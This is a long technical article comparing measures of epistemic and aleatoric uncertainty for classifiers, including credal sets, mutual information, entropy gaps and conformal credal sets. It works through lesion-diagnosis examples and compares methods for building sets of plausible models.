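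They criticize MMI because it uses only upper and lower probabilities, which different credal sets can share. But they also prove that their total-variation measure is exactly half of MMI, so the same objection applies to it. In the previous section's example, one credal set contains only the mixtures of the models (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), and the other contains every distribution within their probability intervals. Both sets have the same upper and lower probabilities for every event, so MMI is 0.25 and the new measure, half the diameter, is 0.125 for both. Yet a credal classifier returns one class for the mixtures and two for the intervals. With total variation, the new measure is much faster to compute than MMI but no more informative. Another distance could change that, for instance one that treats two similar skin conditions as closer than two dissimilar ones.

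### Four intervals compared

With two classes, the generalized Hartley measure and MMI both equal the width of the interval, and the newest measure equals half of it. That leaves the width, the entropy gap and the mutual information to compare. The mutual information in the table is for an ensemble of two equally weighted models, one at each end of the interval.

| Case | Probability of class 1 | Width | Entropy gap | Mutual information |
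|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.006 |

C is more uncertain than A by width and mutual information, but A is more than twice as uncertain as C by the entropy gap. A clinic with time to review only one of the two patients would pick a different one depending on the measure it used.

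This is because entropy is nearly flat around 0.5 and steep near 0 and 1. Every distribution in C has an entropy between 0.72 and 1 bit, so all describe a fairly unpredictable case. In A, the entropies range from 0.29 bits, a nearly settled case, to 0.99 bits, nearly a coin toss. A therefore leaves more doubt than C about how predictable the case is, even though C leaves more doubt about the probability of class 1.

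B and D show the same effect for intervals of equal width. D's entropy gap is about 150 times B's, and its mutual information is about five times B's. Their label-wise variance is the same because, for two equally weighted models, it equals half the squared interval width. It is 0.0008 for both B and D, 0.08 for A and 0.125 for C.

Mutual information also depends on how the second-order distribution weights the candidates. If the distribution spreads its weight evenly over the interval instead of putting it all at the ends, mutual information falls to about 0.05 for A and 0.06 for C. None of the columns shows whether the interval contains 0.5, the one fact that determines a credal classifier's output when there are two classes.

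### What researchers ask of a measure

Researchers judge the measures partly by axioms, properties that any sensible measure should have. González-García and colleagues list four common ones for credal sets:

- **Boundedness:** the measure stays between 0 and some fixed maximum.
- **Continuity:** a small change in the credal set makes only a small change in the measure.
- **Monotonicity:** adding distributions to the set never lowers the measure.
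- **Probability consistency:** when the set contains only one distribution, the measure depends on that distribution alone.

Consistency normally requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be zero when the credal set contains a single distribution, because the probabilities are then not in doubt. It traditionally requires a measure of total uncertainty to equal the Shannon entropy of that distribution. González-García and colleagues add the practical requirement that the value be computable from the set's extreme points alone. Older lists also include rules for combining the uncertainty about two separate variables, but these matter little for a classifier that predicts one class.

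The entropy gap satisfies the monotonicity axiom as stated here, although Chau and colleagues write that it violates monotonicity. Adding distributions to a set cannot lower its highest entropy or raise its lowest, so the gap between them cannot shrink. The lowest entropy, which some researchers use on its own to measure aleatoric uncertainty, does violate the axiom.

The width and the entropy gap therefore satisfy all four axioms, yet they rank A and C differently. Monotonicity does not determine their order, because neither interval contains the other. The axioms exclude some bad measures but still allow many others.

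A fifth requirement, shift invariance, is that moving a credal set without changing its shape should not change its epistemic uncertainty. The width meets this requirement but the entropy gap does not, as B and D show.

Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also object to the direction in which the entropy gap fails. Moving an interval from the middle towards 0 or 1 usually makes the best prediction clearer, but it increases the gap. They trace this to entropy's origin in communication theory, where rare events matter most, whereas the critical region in two-class prediction is around 0.5.

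The entropy gap measures uncertainty about the aleatoric uncertainty. In the same paper, Hüllermeier and colleagues consider this meaningful alongside the Hartley measure, which captures uncertainty about the probability itself. Someone who wants to know whether a case is inherently ambiguous might reasonably use the gap. But it is hard to justify as a flag for unreliable predictions, because it is much higher for D, where every plausible model gives class 1 a probability of at least 93%, than for B, where every plausible model gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

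### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between the candidates, not ignorance about which of them is right. Its main example has two classes and a second-order distribution that is flat from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent knowing nothing. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, but only 0.28 bits, the mutual information, count as epistemic, and the other 0.72 count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for the two-spike distribution from the first section, which has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, even though that distribution leaves only two candidates.

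They also object that mutual information isn't shift-invariant. They report values of 0.04 and 0.08 for flat distributions from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043. The effect exists, but it is much smaller in this example than they suggest. It is larger near the ends of the scale, as with B and D.

Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is right. If the true probability is either 0 or 1, a single observation reveals which, so an observation could hardly be more informative. That property is useful for choosing which example to label next, which is what researchers first proposed the measure for. Wimmer and colleagues object to using it to express how little a model knows.

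Label-wise variance addresses only part of this criticism. Sale and colleagues prove that it is shift-invariant, but it too is higher for the two extreme candidates (1/4 for each class) than for the flat distribution (1/12 for each class).

Wimmer and colleagues want epistemic uncertainty to be highest for the flat distribution and, in the strict version of another axiom, to rise whenever the candidates spread out around an unchanged average. No measure can meet both requirements. Suppose we start with the flat distribution and split the weight on each candidate probability q, moving a share q of it to 1 and the rest to 0. A candidate at 0.7, for example, sends 70% of its weight to 1 and 30% to 0. This spreads the candidates out without changing the average, so the strict axiom requires the resulting distribution, with half its weight at each end, to have higher epistemic uncertainty than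 the flat one. Anyone who thinks of epistemic uncertainty as spread has to accept this ranking, which Wimmer and colleagues find odd, and anyone who thinks of it as ignorance has to reject the strict axiom.

Other authors have responded by asking which measure suits which situation. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) treats several rival measures as special cases of one more general quantity, each correct under particular assumptions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the measure from the decision somebody has to make and the loss that follows from a mistake. Under this second approach, a prediction has no single correct uncertainty value, because different users have different losses.

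### Why volume fails with three or more classes

Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) show in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* that the volume of a credal set is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty when there are two classes, where it is the length of an interval, but not when there are more.

With three classes, the distributions form a triangle, and the volume of a credal set is its area. Two models from the previous section predict (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.30, 0.65). Their mixtures form a line segment, which has zero area, so the volume indicates no epistemic uncertainty even though the models predict different classes. Half the total-variation diameter is 0.30 for the same set.

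Using length instead of area when the set is a segment doesn't help. A very thin triangle around the segment would have an area close to 0, while the segment inside it has a length of about 0.85. The smaller set would score as far more uncertain than the larger one, which violates monotonicity. The measure would also jump as the triangle collapsed into the segment, which violates continuity.

Volume also becomes more sensitive to small changes in a credal set as the number of classes grows. Shrinking the set by 10% in every direction reduces its volume by 10% with two classes, by about 61% with ten, and by more than 99.99% with a hundred, while its diameter falls by 10% in each case. The exact boundary of a credal set is often somewhat arbitrary, so with many classes volume is a poor indicator of the model's knowledge.

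### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

Mutual information and the entropy gap both measure epistemic uncertainty by subtracting aleatoric uncertainty from total uncertainty, which assumes that the total is the sum of the two. Detavernier and De Bock call this assumption questionable because the two are intertwined. Hüllermeier and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with complete ignorance, where a credal set contains every possible distribution. Total and epistemic uncertainty should then both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, which implies that the outcome involves no chance, even though complete ignorance gives no basis for that conclusion.

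The lesion example from the first section shows a similar problem with mutual information. For a type of lesion that the clinic has never seen, a flat second-order distribution gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.72 bits. After the clinic has seen 1,000 such lesions, half of them malignant, the estimate is 0.999 bits. It rises because the clinic knows more about the disease, although the role of chance in the disease has not changed. In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, estimates also changed with the amount of data, but they mostly fell as the training set grew.

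Sale and colleagues defend treating total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Their defense is to define each part as an expected loss. Suppose two models give malignancy the probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 and are equally likely to be right. The best single forecast is 0.75, and its expected squared error, 0.1875, is the total uncertainty. Someone who knew which model was right would forecast that model's probability, and their expected error, 0.1475 on average, is the aleatoric part. The difference of 0.04 is the epistemic part, the extra error expected from not knowing which model is right. With logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the same reasoning gives mutual information as the epistemic part.

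This defence gives the sum a clear meaning, but all three quantities are averages over the model's second-order distribution. They are expected losses under that distribution, and the actual aleatoric uncertainty may be higher or lower. So although the subtraction is valid for these expected losses, it is a doubtful way to estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from chance.

For credal sets, reporting aleatoric uncertainty as a range avoids the false precision. Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest this, and González-García and colleagues build it into their method. They define the aleatoric uncertainty of a distribution as 1 minus its highest class probability, which is the chance of error if that distribution is true. The range is 0.05 to 0.45 for case A and 0.48 to 0.50 for case B, so in case B chance will cause many errors whichever model is right.

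Their total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest lower probability of any class. It is the worst error rate that any plausible distribution allows, if the user chooses the class for which that worst rate is lowest. When the probability of class 1 runs from a to b, the total still divides into a sum that Hüllermeier and colleagues had already found for two classes:

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a).

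The middle term is the lowest plausible aleatoric uncertainty, and the last is the width. Case A gives 0.45 = 0.05 + 0.40, and case C gives 0.70 = 0.20 + 0.50. The aleatoric term cannot exceed 0.5, while the width can reach 1, which Hüllermeier and colleagues admit is a little peculiar. However, the total distinguishes a coin known to be fair (0.5) from one about which nothing is known (1), whereas the highest entropy is 1 bit for both.

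The total uncertainty is 0.52 for case B and 0.07 for case D, although their intervals are equally wide. With two classes, this measure is at least 0.5 exactly when the interval contains 0.5, so it includes the information about the predicted class that the width omits.

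## Where the two flags agree and disagree

The four cases from the previous section cover every combination of the two flags. A spread measure needs a cut-off to act as a flag, so suppose the user flags any interval wider than 0.2. (Any cut-off between 0.04 and 0.40 would flag the same cases.) With two classes, the credal classifier flags every interval that contains 0.5, so it needs no cut-off.

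| Case | Probability of class 1 | Width | Credal output | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.40 | class 1 | width only |
| B | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.04 | both classes | credal classifier only |
| C | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.50 | both classes | both |
| D | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.04 | class 1 | neither |

In A, the plausible models give different probabilities for class 1, but they all predict it. In B, they give nearly the same probability, but it is so close to one half that they predict different classes.

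### Spread against margin

With two classes, the credal output is indeterminate exactly when

width of the interval ≥ margin at its midpoint.

If class 1 has probability m at the interval's midpoint, and m is at least 0.5, the margin there is m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1, which is twice the distance from m to 0.5. The interval extends half its width to either side of m, so it reaches 0.5, making the output indeterminate, when its width is at least the margin. The output is determinate for A, with a width of 0.40 and a margin of 0.50, and for D, with a width of 0.04 and a margin of 0.90. It is indeterminate for B, with a width of 0.04 and a margin of 0, and for C, with a width of 0.50 and a margin of 0.10.

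A credal classifier therefore compares the spread with the margin, while the width measures only the spread. The predicted class's probability, or ordinary confidence, depends only on the margin. At the interval midpoints, it is 0.50 for B, 0.55 for C, 0.75 for A and 0.95 for D. A user who rejects the least confident predictions first would start with B, while one who rejects the widest intervals first would start with C, then A, with B and D tied.

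A credal classifier can flag a case that has no epistemic uncertainty. If every plausible model gives both classes a probability of exactly 0.5, the width of the probability interval is zero, but the classes are tied and the classifier returns both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as full aleatoric uncertainty.

### Epistemic measures that ignore harmless spread

Not every epistemic uncertainty measure flags case A. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives one from the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This measure is the expected fall in the error rate if the user learned which model was right.

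Suppose case C consists of two equally weighted models that give class 1 probabilities of 0.30 and 0.80. Their average is 0.55, so the ensemble predicts class 1. If the 0.80 model is right, learning this would not change the prediction. If the 0.30 model is right, switching to class 2 would reduce the error rate from 70% to 30%. Learning which model is right would therefore reduce the error rate by 0.20 on average. In case A the reduction is zero, because both models predict class 1.

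Hüllermeier and Waegeman also describe a measure that Senge and colleagues proposed in 2014. If the probability of class 1 lies between a and b, the support for class 1 is 2b − 1 and the support for class 2 is 1 − 2a, with negative values set to zero. The epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two, and the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger. The epistemic uncertainty is zero unless some plausible models favour class 1 and others favour class 2.

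Antonucci and colleagues turned the credal classifier's test into a third score. They take the lowest plausible odds of class 1 against class 2, a/(1 − a), and of class 2 against class 1, (1 − b)/b, and keep the larger. The output is determinate if the score is above 1, and lower scores mean more uncertainty.

| Case | Width | Zero-one measure | Senge's measure | Lowest odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
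| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

All three scores rank C first and B second. Unlike the credal flag, they also show that the disagreement in B hardly matters. Knowing the right model would reduce the error rate by 2 percentage points in B and by 20 in C.

Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, ranked every interval whose ends are whole percentages by the odds score and by Senge's epistemic measure. The rank correlation was about 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. The odds score had almost no correlation with Senge's aleatoric measure.

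A user therefore can't tell from the name "epistemic uncertainty" whether a measure will flag A. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that their zero-one measure can be zero even when the true probabilities are poorly known. In the rest of this section, "spread measure" means a measure, such as the width or mutual information, that is sensitive to differences in probability even when the predicted class is the same.

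### With three or more classes

With two classes, any change in the probability of one class changes the margin between them, but with three, the plausible models can differ only in the probabilities they give the runners-up. Suppose one model gives classes a, b and c the probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and another gives them (0.50, 0.05, 0.45). The total-variation distance between the models is 0.40, as large as the width in case A. Their average is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), which has a margin of 0.25. The spread exceeds the margin, but the output is still determinate because every mixture of the two models gives class a a probability of 0.50 and each other class at most 0.45.

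Part of the two-class rule still holds with more than two classes. If every plausible distribution is within a total-variation distance d of the learned one, the predicted class can lose at most d in probability and a rival can gain at most d. A margin above 2d between the predicted class and the runner-up therefore guarantees a determinate output. With a smaller margin, whether the output is determinate depends on which classes the models disagree about.

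Confidence and margin can also rank cases differently. The distributions (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) give the predicted class the same probability, but the first has a much smaller margin, so a very small change in it could alter the prediction. A user has to choose between confidence, margin and entropy only when there are three or more classes, because with two, as Nguyen and colleagues note, these measures all rank cases in the same order.

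### Ten lesions and a hundred lesions

Two types of lesion can get the same credal output for different reasons. Suppose a clinic has seen six malignant and four benign lesions of one type, and 51 malignant and 49 benign lesions of another. With s = 3 imaginary observations, the output is indeterminate for both types, because their malignant and benign counts differ by only 2 and a determinate output requires a difference of more than 3.

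| Malignant and benign | Probability of malignancy | Width | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.46 to 0.69 | 0.23 | both classes |
| 51 and 49 | 0.495 to 0.524 | 0.03 | both classes |

A spread measure separates the two types, which helps a clinic decide where to collect more data. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the share of malignant lesions is 0.31 to 0.83 for the first type and 0.41 to 0.61 for the second. These intervals are wider than Walley's intervals in the table, which only show how much the estimate depends on the prior. If the true share for the first type is 0.83, the clinic could eventually classify such lesions with an error rate of 17%. For the second type, even the most favourable value in the interval leaves an error rate of 39%. More data could settle how to classify the first type, but would probably confirm that classifying the second is close to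 a coin toss.

Senge's measure makes the same distinction when computed directly from the counts. It weights each candidate probability θ by its relative likelihood, which is how well θ explains the counts compared with the best-fitting candidate. Each θ supports malignancy to a degree equal to the smaller of its relative likelihood and 2θ − 1, and the overall support for malignancy is the largest of these values. The support for benign uses 1 − 2θ instead of 2θ − 1. Counts of 6 and 4 give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.29 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.48, while counts of 51 and 49 give 0.17 and 0.80.

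Nguyen and colleagues use a similar contrast, between one example of each class and a hundred of each, to criticize scores that use only the learned probabilities.

More data can also remove the credal flag without improving the predictions. Suppose exactly half of all lesions of some type are malignant. Chance alone makes the malignant and benign counts differ by more than 3 about 76% of the time after 100 lesions, and about 92% after 1,000. When they do, the output is determinate, but half of the predictions are still wrong.

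### From a large spread to an unreliable prediction

Someone who treats a large spread as a sign of unreliability might argue as follows:

1. The plausible probabilities for this case are far apart.
2. The true probability may therefore be far from the learned one.
3. If so, the predicted class may be the wrong choice.
4. The prediction is therefore unreliable.

In case A, the first two steps are correct but the third fails, because class 1 is the better choice whether its true probability is 0.55 or 0.95.

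*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about a software agent that can pay a language model for advice. It notes that the agent's total uncertainty can be high even when every plausible model selects the same action, and that advice then cannot improve the decision. Novelty is no better a guide to when advice would help, because an unfamiliar situation can have one obviously best action, while a familiar one can have several that are almost equally good.

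A defender of the spread measure can fairly object to treating A as safe, because reliability concerns the chance of an error, not whether another class would be better. A's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 45%, and a doctor might well refuse to rely on that prediction. But A is risky because the lower probability of its predicted class is only 0.55, not because its interval is wide, so a cautious doctor needs to know that lower probability. An interval from 0.55 to 0.57 is one-twentieth as wide and has the same worst error rate, 45%. Its best error rate is 43%, so it is less reliable than A, although a spread measure would rank it as much more certain.

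### From an indeterminate output to an unreliable prediction

The corresponding argument for the credal flag is:

1. The plausible models predict different classes.
2. The predicted class may therefore not be the best choice.
3. A prediction that may not be the best choice is likely to be wrong.
4. The prediction is therefore unreliable.

Case B satisfies the first two steps, and the conclusion is true because the prediction will be wrong between 48% and 52% of the time. But most of those errors are aleatoric, and the disagreement between the models explains few of them. A user who picked the worse class would be wrong only 4 percentage points more often than one who picked the better class.

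The third step does not always hold. The clinic that had seen only one lesion, of a type that is malignant 99% of the time, got an indeterminate output, even though a prediction of malignant would be wrong only 1% of the time.

An indeterminate output means that an error rate of 50% or more is plausible, however many classes there are. Under some plausible distribution, a rival class is at least as probable as the predicted class. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the predicted class has a probability of at most 0.5 under that distribution. This doesn't make such an error rate likely, and whether it is even a realistic possibility depends on how the user chose the set of plausible models.

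### When neither flag is raised

A determinate output can be wrong about half the time, as in the clinic with 501 malignant and 499 benign lesions, where the spread was only about 0.001. With three classes, the error rate can be higher. If every plausible model gives the classes the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the models agree completely, but the prediction is wrong 60% of the time. Low confidence reveals the problem in both examples, as does the total uncertainty measure that González-García and colleagues use, which is about 0.50 in the first and 0.60 in the second.

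Errors that all the models share are harder to detect. Suppose 30% of lesions are malignant, and a classifier uses ten features that always occur together. Each is present in 60% of malignant lesions and 40% of benign ones. A new lesion has all ten. Since the ten features amount to one piece of evidence, the correct weights are 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for malignant and 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 for benign, so the probability of malignancy is 0.39.

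Naive Bayes treats the features as independent, so it counts the same evidence ten times. It compares 0.30 × 0.60¹⁰ with 0.70 × 0.40¹⁰ and gives malignancy a probability of 0.96. With enough training data, every naive Bayes classifier in an ensemble will give nearly the same probability. The spread is small, the output is determinate and the confidence is high, yet 61% of these predictions are wrong. More data of the same kind would only reduce the spread further.

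Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this with logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. They suggest that its epistemic uncertainty disappeared quickly because the boundary settled early in training, whether or not a straight line was appropriate.

Models can agree even on cases unlike anything in the training data. Instead of training an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout saves computation by running one neural network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) found that this method rated some of these cases among its most certain. The paper attributes this to extreme inputs, which can saturate the network so that it gives the same prediction whichever units are off.

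### Sorting the flagged cases

Since predictions can be doubtful for different reasons, Sun and colleagues proposed sorting the flagged ones by cause. Their method compares a new case with earlier ones using the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final step. Cases with similar representations count as similar. The method has three categories:

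- An out-of-distribution case resembles the training data less than any of the training examples do.
- A boundary case resembles labelled validation examples that the network correctly assigned to a different class from the one it now predicts. (Validation examples are labelled cases kept apart from the training data.)
- A high-error case resembles validation examples that the network wrongly assigned to the class it now predicts.

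A case can be both a boundary case and a high-error case, and some flagged cases fit none of the categories.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The 11,000 test images also included 1,000 pictures of clothing as outliers. The method identified every clothing picture as out-of-distribution. Its F1 scores were 0.96 for boundary cases and 0.92 for high-error cases. An F1 score combines the share of identified cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1. They then used the categories to compare uncertainty methods. The 5% of images that deep ensembles rated most uncertain were almost all out-of-distribution, which was not true of Monte Carlo dropout.

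The categories don't match the distinction between spread and margin. A boundary case may be inherently ambiguous, like B, or lie between two classes because the network has seen too few examples, like C. The high-error category adds information that neither flag contains, because it uses the network's record on labelled cases. In the naive Bayes example, a similar check would find many benign validation lesions that the classifier had labelled malignant. But the user would have to run the check on every prediction, since no flag would single out the new lesion.

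More recent work compares or combines scores instead of assigning causes. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information was best at detecting out-of-distribution cases, while their zero-one measure was best at choosing which examples to label next. Detavernier and De Bock plotted predictions for a breast cancer data set by their aleatoric uncertainty and by how large a perturbation was needed to change each one. The wrong predictions tended to have high uncertainty and to change under small perturbations. Predictions with the same uncertainty often differed in how large a perturbation was needed to change them, so each score could help rank cases that the other scored equally.

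### Would the choice change, or are the probabilities poorly known?

A credal classifier shows whether another plausible model would lead to a different choice, so its result depends on the choice the user has to make. Suppose class 1 is malignant and a clinic refers every patient whose probability of malignancy is above 10%. All four intervals lie above 0.10, so the plausible models agree on a referral in every case, including B and C. If the clinic instead reserves some treatment for patients above 60%, the models disagree about A and C but agree about B, even though the spread in each case does not depend on the rule.

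*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends starting from the decision. On that view, someone who only needs to choose a class should prefer the credal flag or an uncertainty measure such as the zero-one measure. A spread measure shows how poorly the probabilities are known, which is useful to someone who will use the probabilities themselves. Every plausible model gives patient A the same diagnosis, but her doctor can only tell her that her risk is between 55% and 95%. The doctor can tell patient B that her risk is about 50%, even though the models disagree about her diagnosis.

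Caprio and colleagues use a single credal set both to measure epistemic uncertainty and to decide whether to return several classes or none, so a user doesn't have to build a separate model for each.

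## Which set of plausible models is the right one

Credal classifiers and epistemic uncertainty measures both start from a set of plausible models. The examples so far took this set as given, but in practice someone has to build it. Ideally, it would contain the true distribution for the new case and little else. The table lists six ways to build it.

| Method | What the set contains | What the user chooses | Guarantee |
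|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Dirichlet model | Predictions under every prior of a fixed strength | The strength s | None about the true distribution |
| Relative likelihood | Predictions of every model that fits the training data nearly as well as the best one | A cut-off α | Approximate, and only for simple, correct models |
| Decalibration | Predictions of one model after changes to its scores that fit the training data nearly as well | A cut-off α | None about the true distribution |
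| Ensemble | Predictions of networks with different random starts or resampled data | The number of networks and which to discard | None |
| Assumed shifts | Predictions of networks trained for different degrees of distribution shift | The largest shift | None |
| Conformal credal set | Distributions close enough to a prediction, judged by past errors | An error rate and a measure of closeness | Contains the true distribution in a chosen share of cases |

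### Sets from priors and likelihoods

The imprecise Dirichlet model gives the range of predictions that priors of strength s would produce. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier note in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) that classifiers built on it offer no formal guarantee. The range often misses the true probability. Suppose half of all lesions of some type are malignant and a clinic has seen 100 of them. With s = 1, the range contains 0.5 only if exactly 50 of the 100 were malignant, which has a probability of 8%. After 1,000 lesions, the probability is 2.5%. It falls because the range's width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the typical error of the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The range measures how much the prior matters, which is a small part of the uncertainty once there is a lot of data.

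Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, choose models by how well they fit. The likelihood L(h) of a model h is the probability that it gives to the observed training labels. They keep every model whose relative likelihood is at least α:

L(h) / L(best model) ≥ α.

For six malignant and four benign lesions, the best estimate is 0.6, and the set depends on α as follows:

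| Cut-off α | Probability of malignancy | Credal output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.67 | malignant |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.77 | both classes |
| 0.15 | 0.30 to 0.85 | both classes |

Löhr and colleagues use a similar example. Ten tosses of a fair coin give an estimate of 0.6, and a cut-off of 0.9 excludes the true value of 0.5.

With a simple, correct model and plentiful data, a cut-off of 0.15 gives an interval that contains an unknown probability about 95% of the time. Neural networks generally violate the conditions for this result. It also fails if the model is wrong. In the earlier naive Bayes example, where ten features always occurred together, more data would narrow the set around 0.96, although the true probability was 0.39.

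Nobody can list every neural network whose likelihood is above a cut-off, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with an ensemble. They stop training each network when its likelihood reaches an assigned fraction of the best network's. Because networks tend to end up close together, they also initialize each one to give nearly all the probability to one particular class in every case. It is not yet known how many networks a good approximation needs.

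*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* uses one trained model instead of an ensemble. It adds a constant to the model's score for one class on every training example and finds how far that constant can move up or down before the likelihood falls below α times its original value. Applying the two extreme constants to a new case gives the upper and lower probabilities of the class.

The constants are the same for every case, so the interval depends only on the probability the model gave. Suppose the score for malignancy can move by 0.2 either way. A probability of 0.60 becomes the interval 0.55 to 0.65, and 0.95 becomes 0.94 to 0.96. A familiar lesion and one unlike anything in the training data get the same interval if the model gave both a probability of 0.60. The method can distinguish them only if the model was less confident about the unfamiliar one.

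### Sets from several networks

An ordinary ensemble collects the predictions of models trained from different random starts. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* argues that disagreement among these models mainly reflects the randomness of training rather than more substantive sources of uncertainty. Training each model on resampled data instead shows how much predictions would vary between samples from the same source, but not how they would change if the data came from a different source. *Position* reports that deep ensembles give the best uncertainty estimates in practice but have been criticized for their weak theoretical foundations.

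The size of the set also depends on the number of networks. If their predictions were spread evenly over some range, five networks would span 67% of it on average, and twenty would span 90%. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes a related paradox, in which adding a source of information to a set of mixtures can widen the set but never narrow it. A single outlier can widen it a lot. In the ensemble whose predicted probabilities of malignancy ranged from 0.42 to 0.61, a sixth network predicting 0.80 would double the width from 0.19 to 0.38.

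Some researchers therefore discard the networks farthest from a representative prediction. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) drops 40% of its 20 networks in one experiment to balance how often the set contains the truth against how large it is. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps all ten of its networks because earlier studies found that keeping them all works best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Both choices are reasonable, but they are based on what the researchers want the set to do, not on evidence about which networks are plausible.

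*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* trains each network in an ensemble for a different amount of distribution shift. Each network trains on a different fraction of every batch, chosen by highest loss. The fractions range from the whole batch down to a minimum that the user sets, one half by default. With five networks and batches of 128, the networks train on 128, 112, 96, 80 and 64 examples per batch.

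Training on the hardest half prepares a network for the worst population in which no training example has more than twice its original weight. If 6% of the training cases were malignant, at most 12% could be malignant in such a population, so a hospital where 20% are malignant lies outside the assumed range. The paper calls the choice of range subjective because nobody knows the actual test distribution. It also rules out training on less than half of the examples, but only because training on so few can become unstable. The method's benchmark results changed little with the setting, but this doesn't show that any real hospital lies within the range.

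### Conformal credal sets

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to decide how large a set of predictions should be. Javanmardi and colleagues apply it to credal sets as follows:

1. Train a classifier.
2. Take a separate group of calibration cases for which the full class distribution is available, not just one label.
3. Measure the distance between the predicted and the actual distribution for each calibration case.
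4. Find the distance that covers the desired share of those cases. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, it is the 90th smallest.
5. For a new case, return every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

If the total variation distance is 0.12 and the classifier gives malignancy a probability of 0.70, the interval is 0.58 to 0.82. Such sets are guaranteed to contain the true distribution at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, because larger errors on the calibration cases produce larger sets.

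The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Cases drawn independently from a single distribution are exchangeable. The assumption fails when the new case comes from a hospital whose patients differ from those in the calibration set.

It also requires probabilistic labels. Javanmardi and colleagues use ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people, but they acknowledge that true distributions will rarely be available. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* that with a finite number of annotators, the guarantee applies to the distribution obtained by combining their labels. In medicine, that distribution can differ from the one a user cares about. For example, if seven out of ten dermatologists call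 a lesion malignant, that does not mean 70% of such lesions are malignant.

Finally, the guarantee is an average over cases. If one lesion in ten is rare, sets that contain the truth for 95% of common lesions and 45% of rare ones have 90% coverage overall. Coverage may therefore be lowest for the cases that most need a flag.

Even when all the assumptions hold, different sets can satisfy the guarantee. With two classes and the distance above, every interval extends 0.12 to either side of the prediction, unless it reaches 0 or 1. A credal classifier would therefore flag the predictions between 0.38 and 0.62, as an ordinary confidence threshold would, and the interval widths would be of little use for ranking the cases. A second version by Javanmardi and colleagues starts from a network that predicts a second-order distribution, which allows the size of the set to vary from case to case.

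Caprio and colleagues get a set of a different shape by giving each class a score and keeping the candidate distributions whose average score reaches a threshold. If the scores are the model's own probabilities, 0.7 for malignant and 0.3 for benign, a candidate that gives malignancy a probability θ has an average score of 0.7θ + 0.3(1 − θ). With a threshold of 0.5, the set contains every θ from 0.5 to 1. It could have the same 90% guarantee as the interval from 0.58 to 0.82.

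### Why training data cannot settle the size

Suppose one hospital has recorded 60 malignant lesions among 100 of some type, and a second hospital adopts its classifier. The malignancy rate for these lesions at the second hospital might also be 60%, or it might be only 30%. A method that uses only the first hospital's records returns the same set of plausible probabilities in either case, so the set must contain both 0.30 and 0.60 to be right in both. The same reasoning applies to every other rate, so only the whole range from 0 to 1 is safe. Anyone who uses a narrower set is assuming that some rates will not occur at the second hospital.

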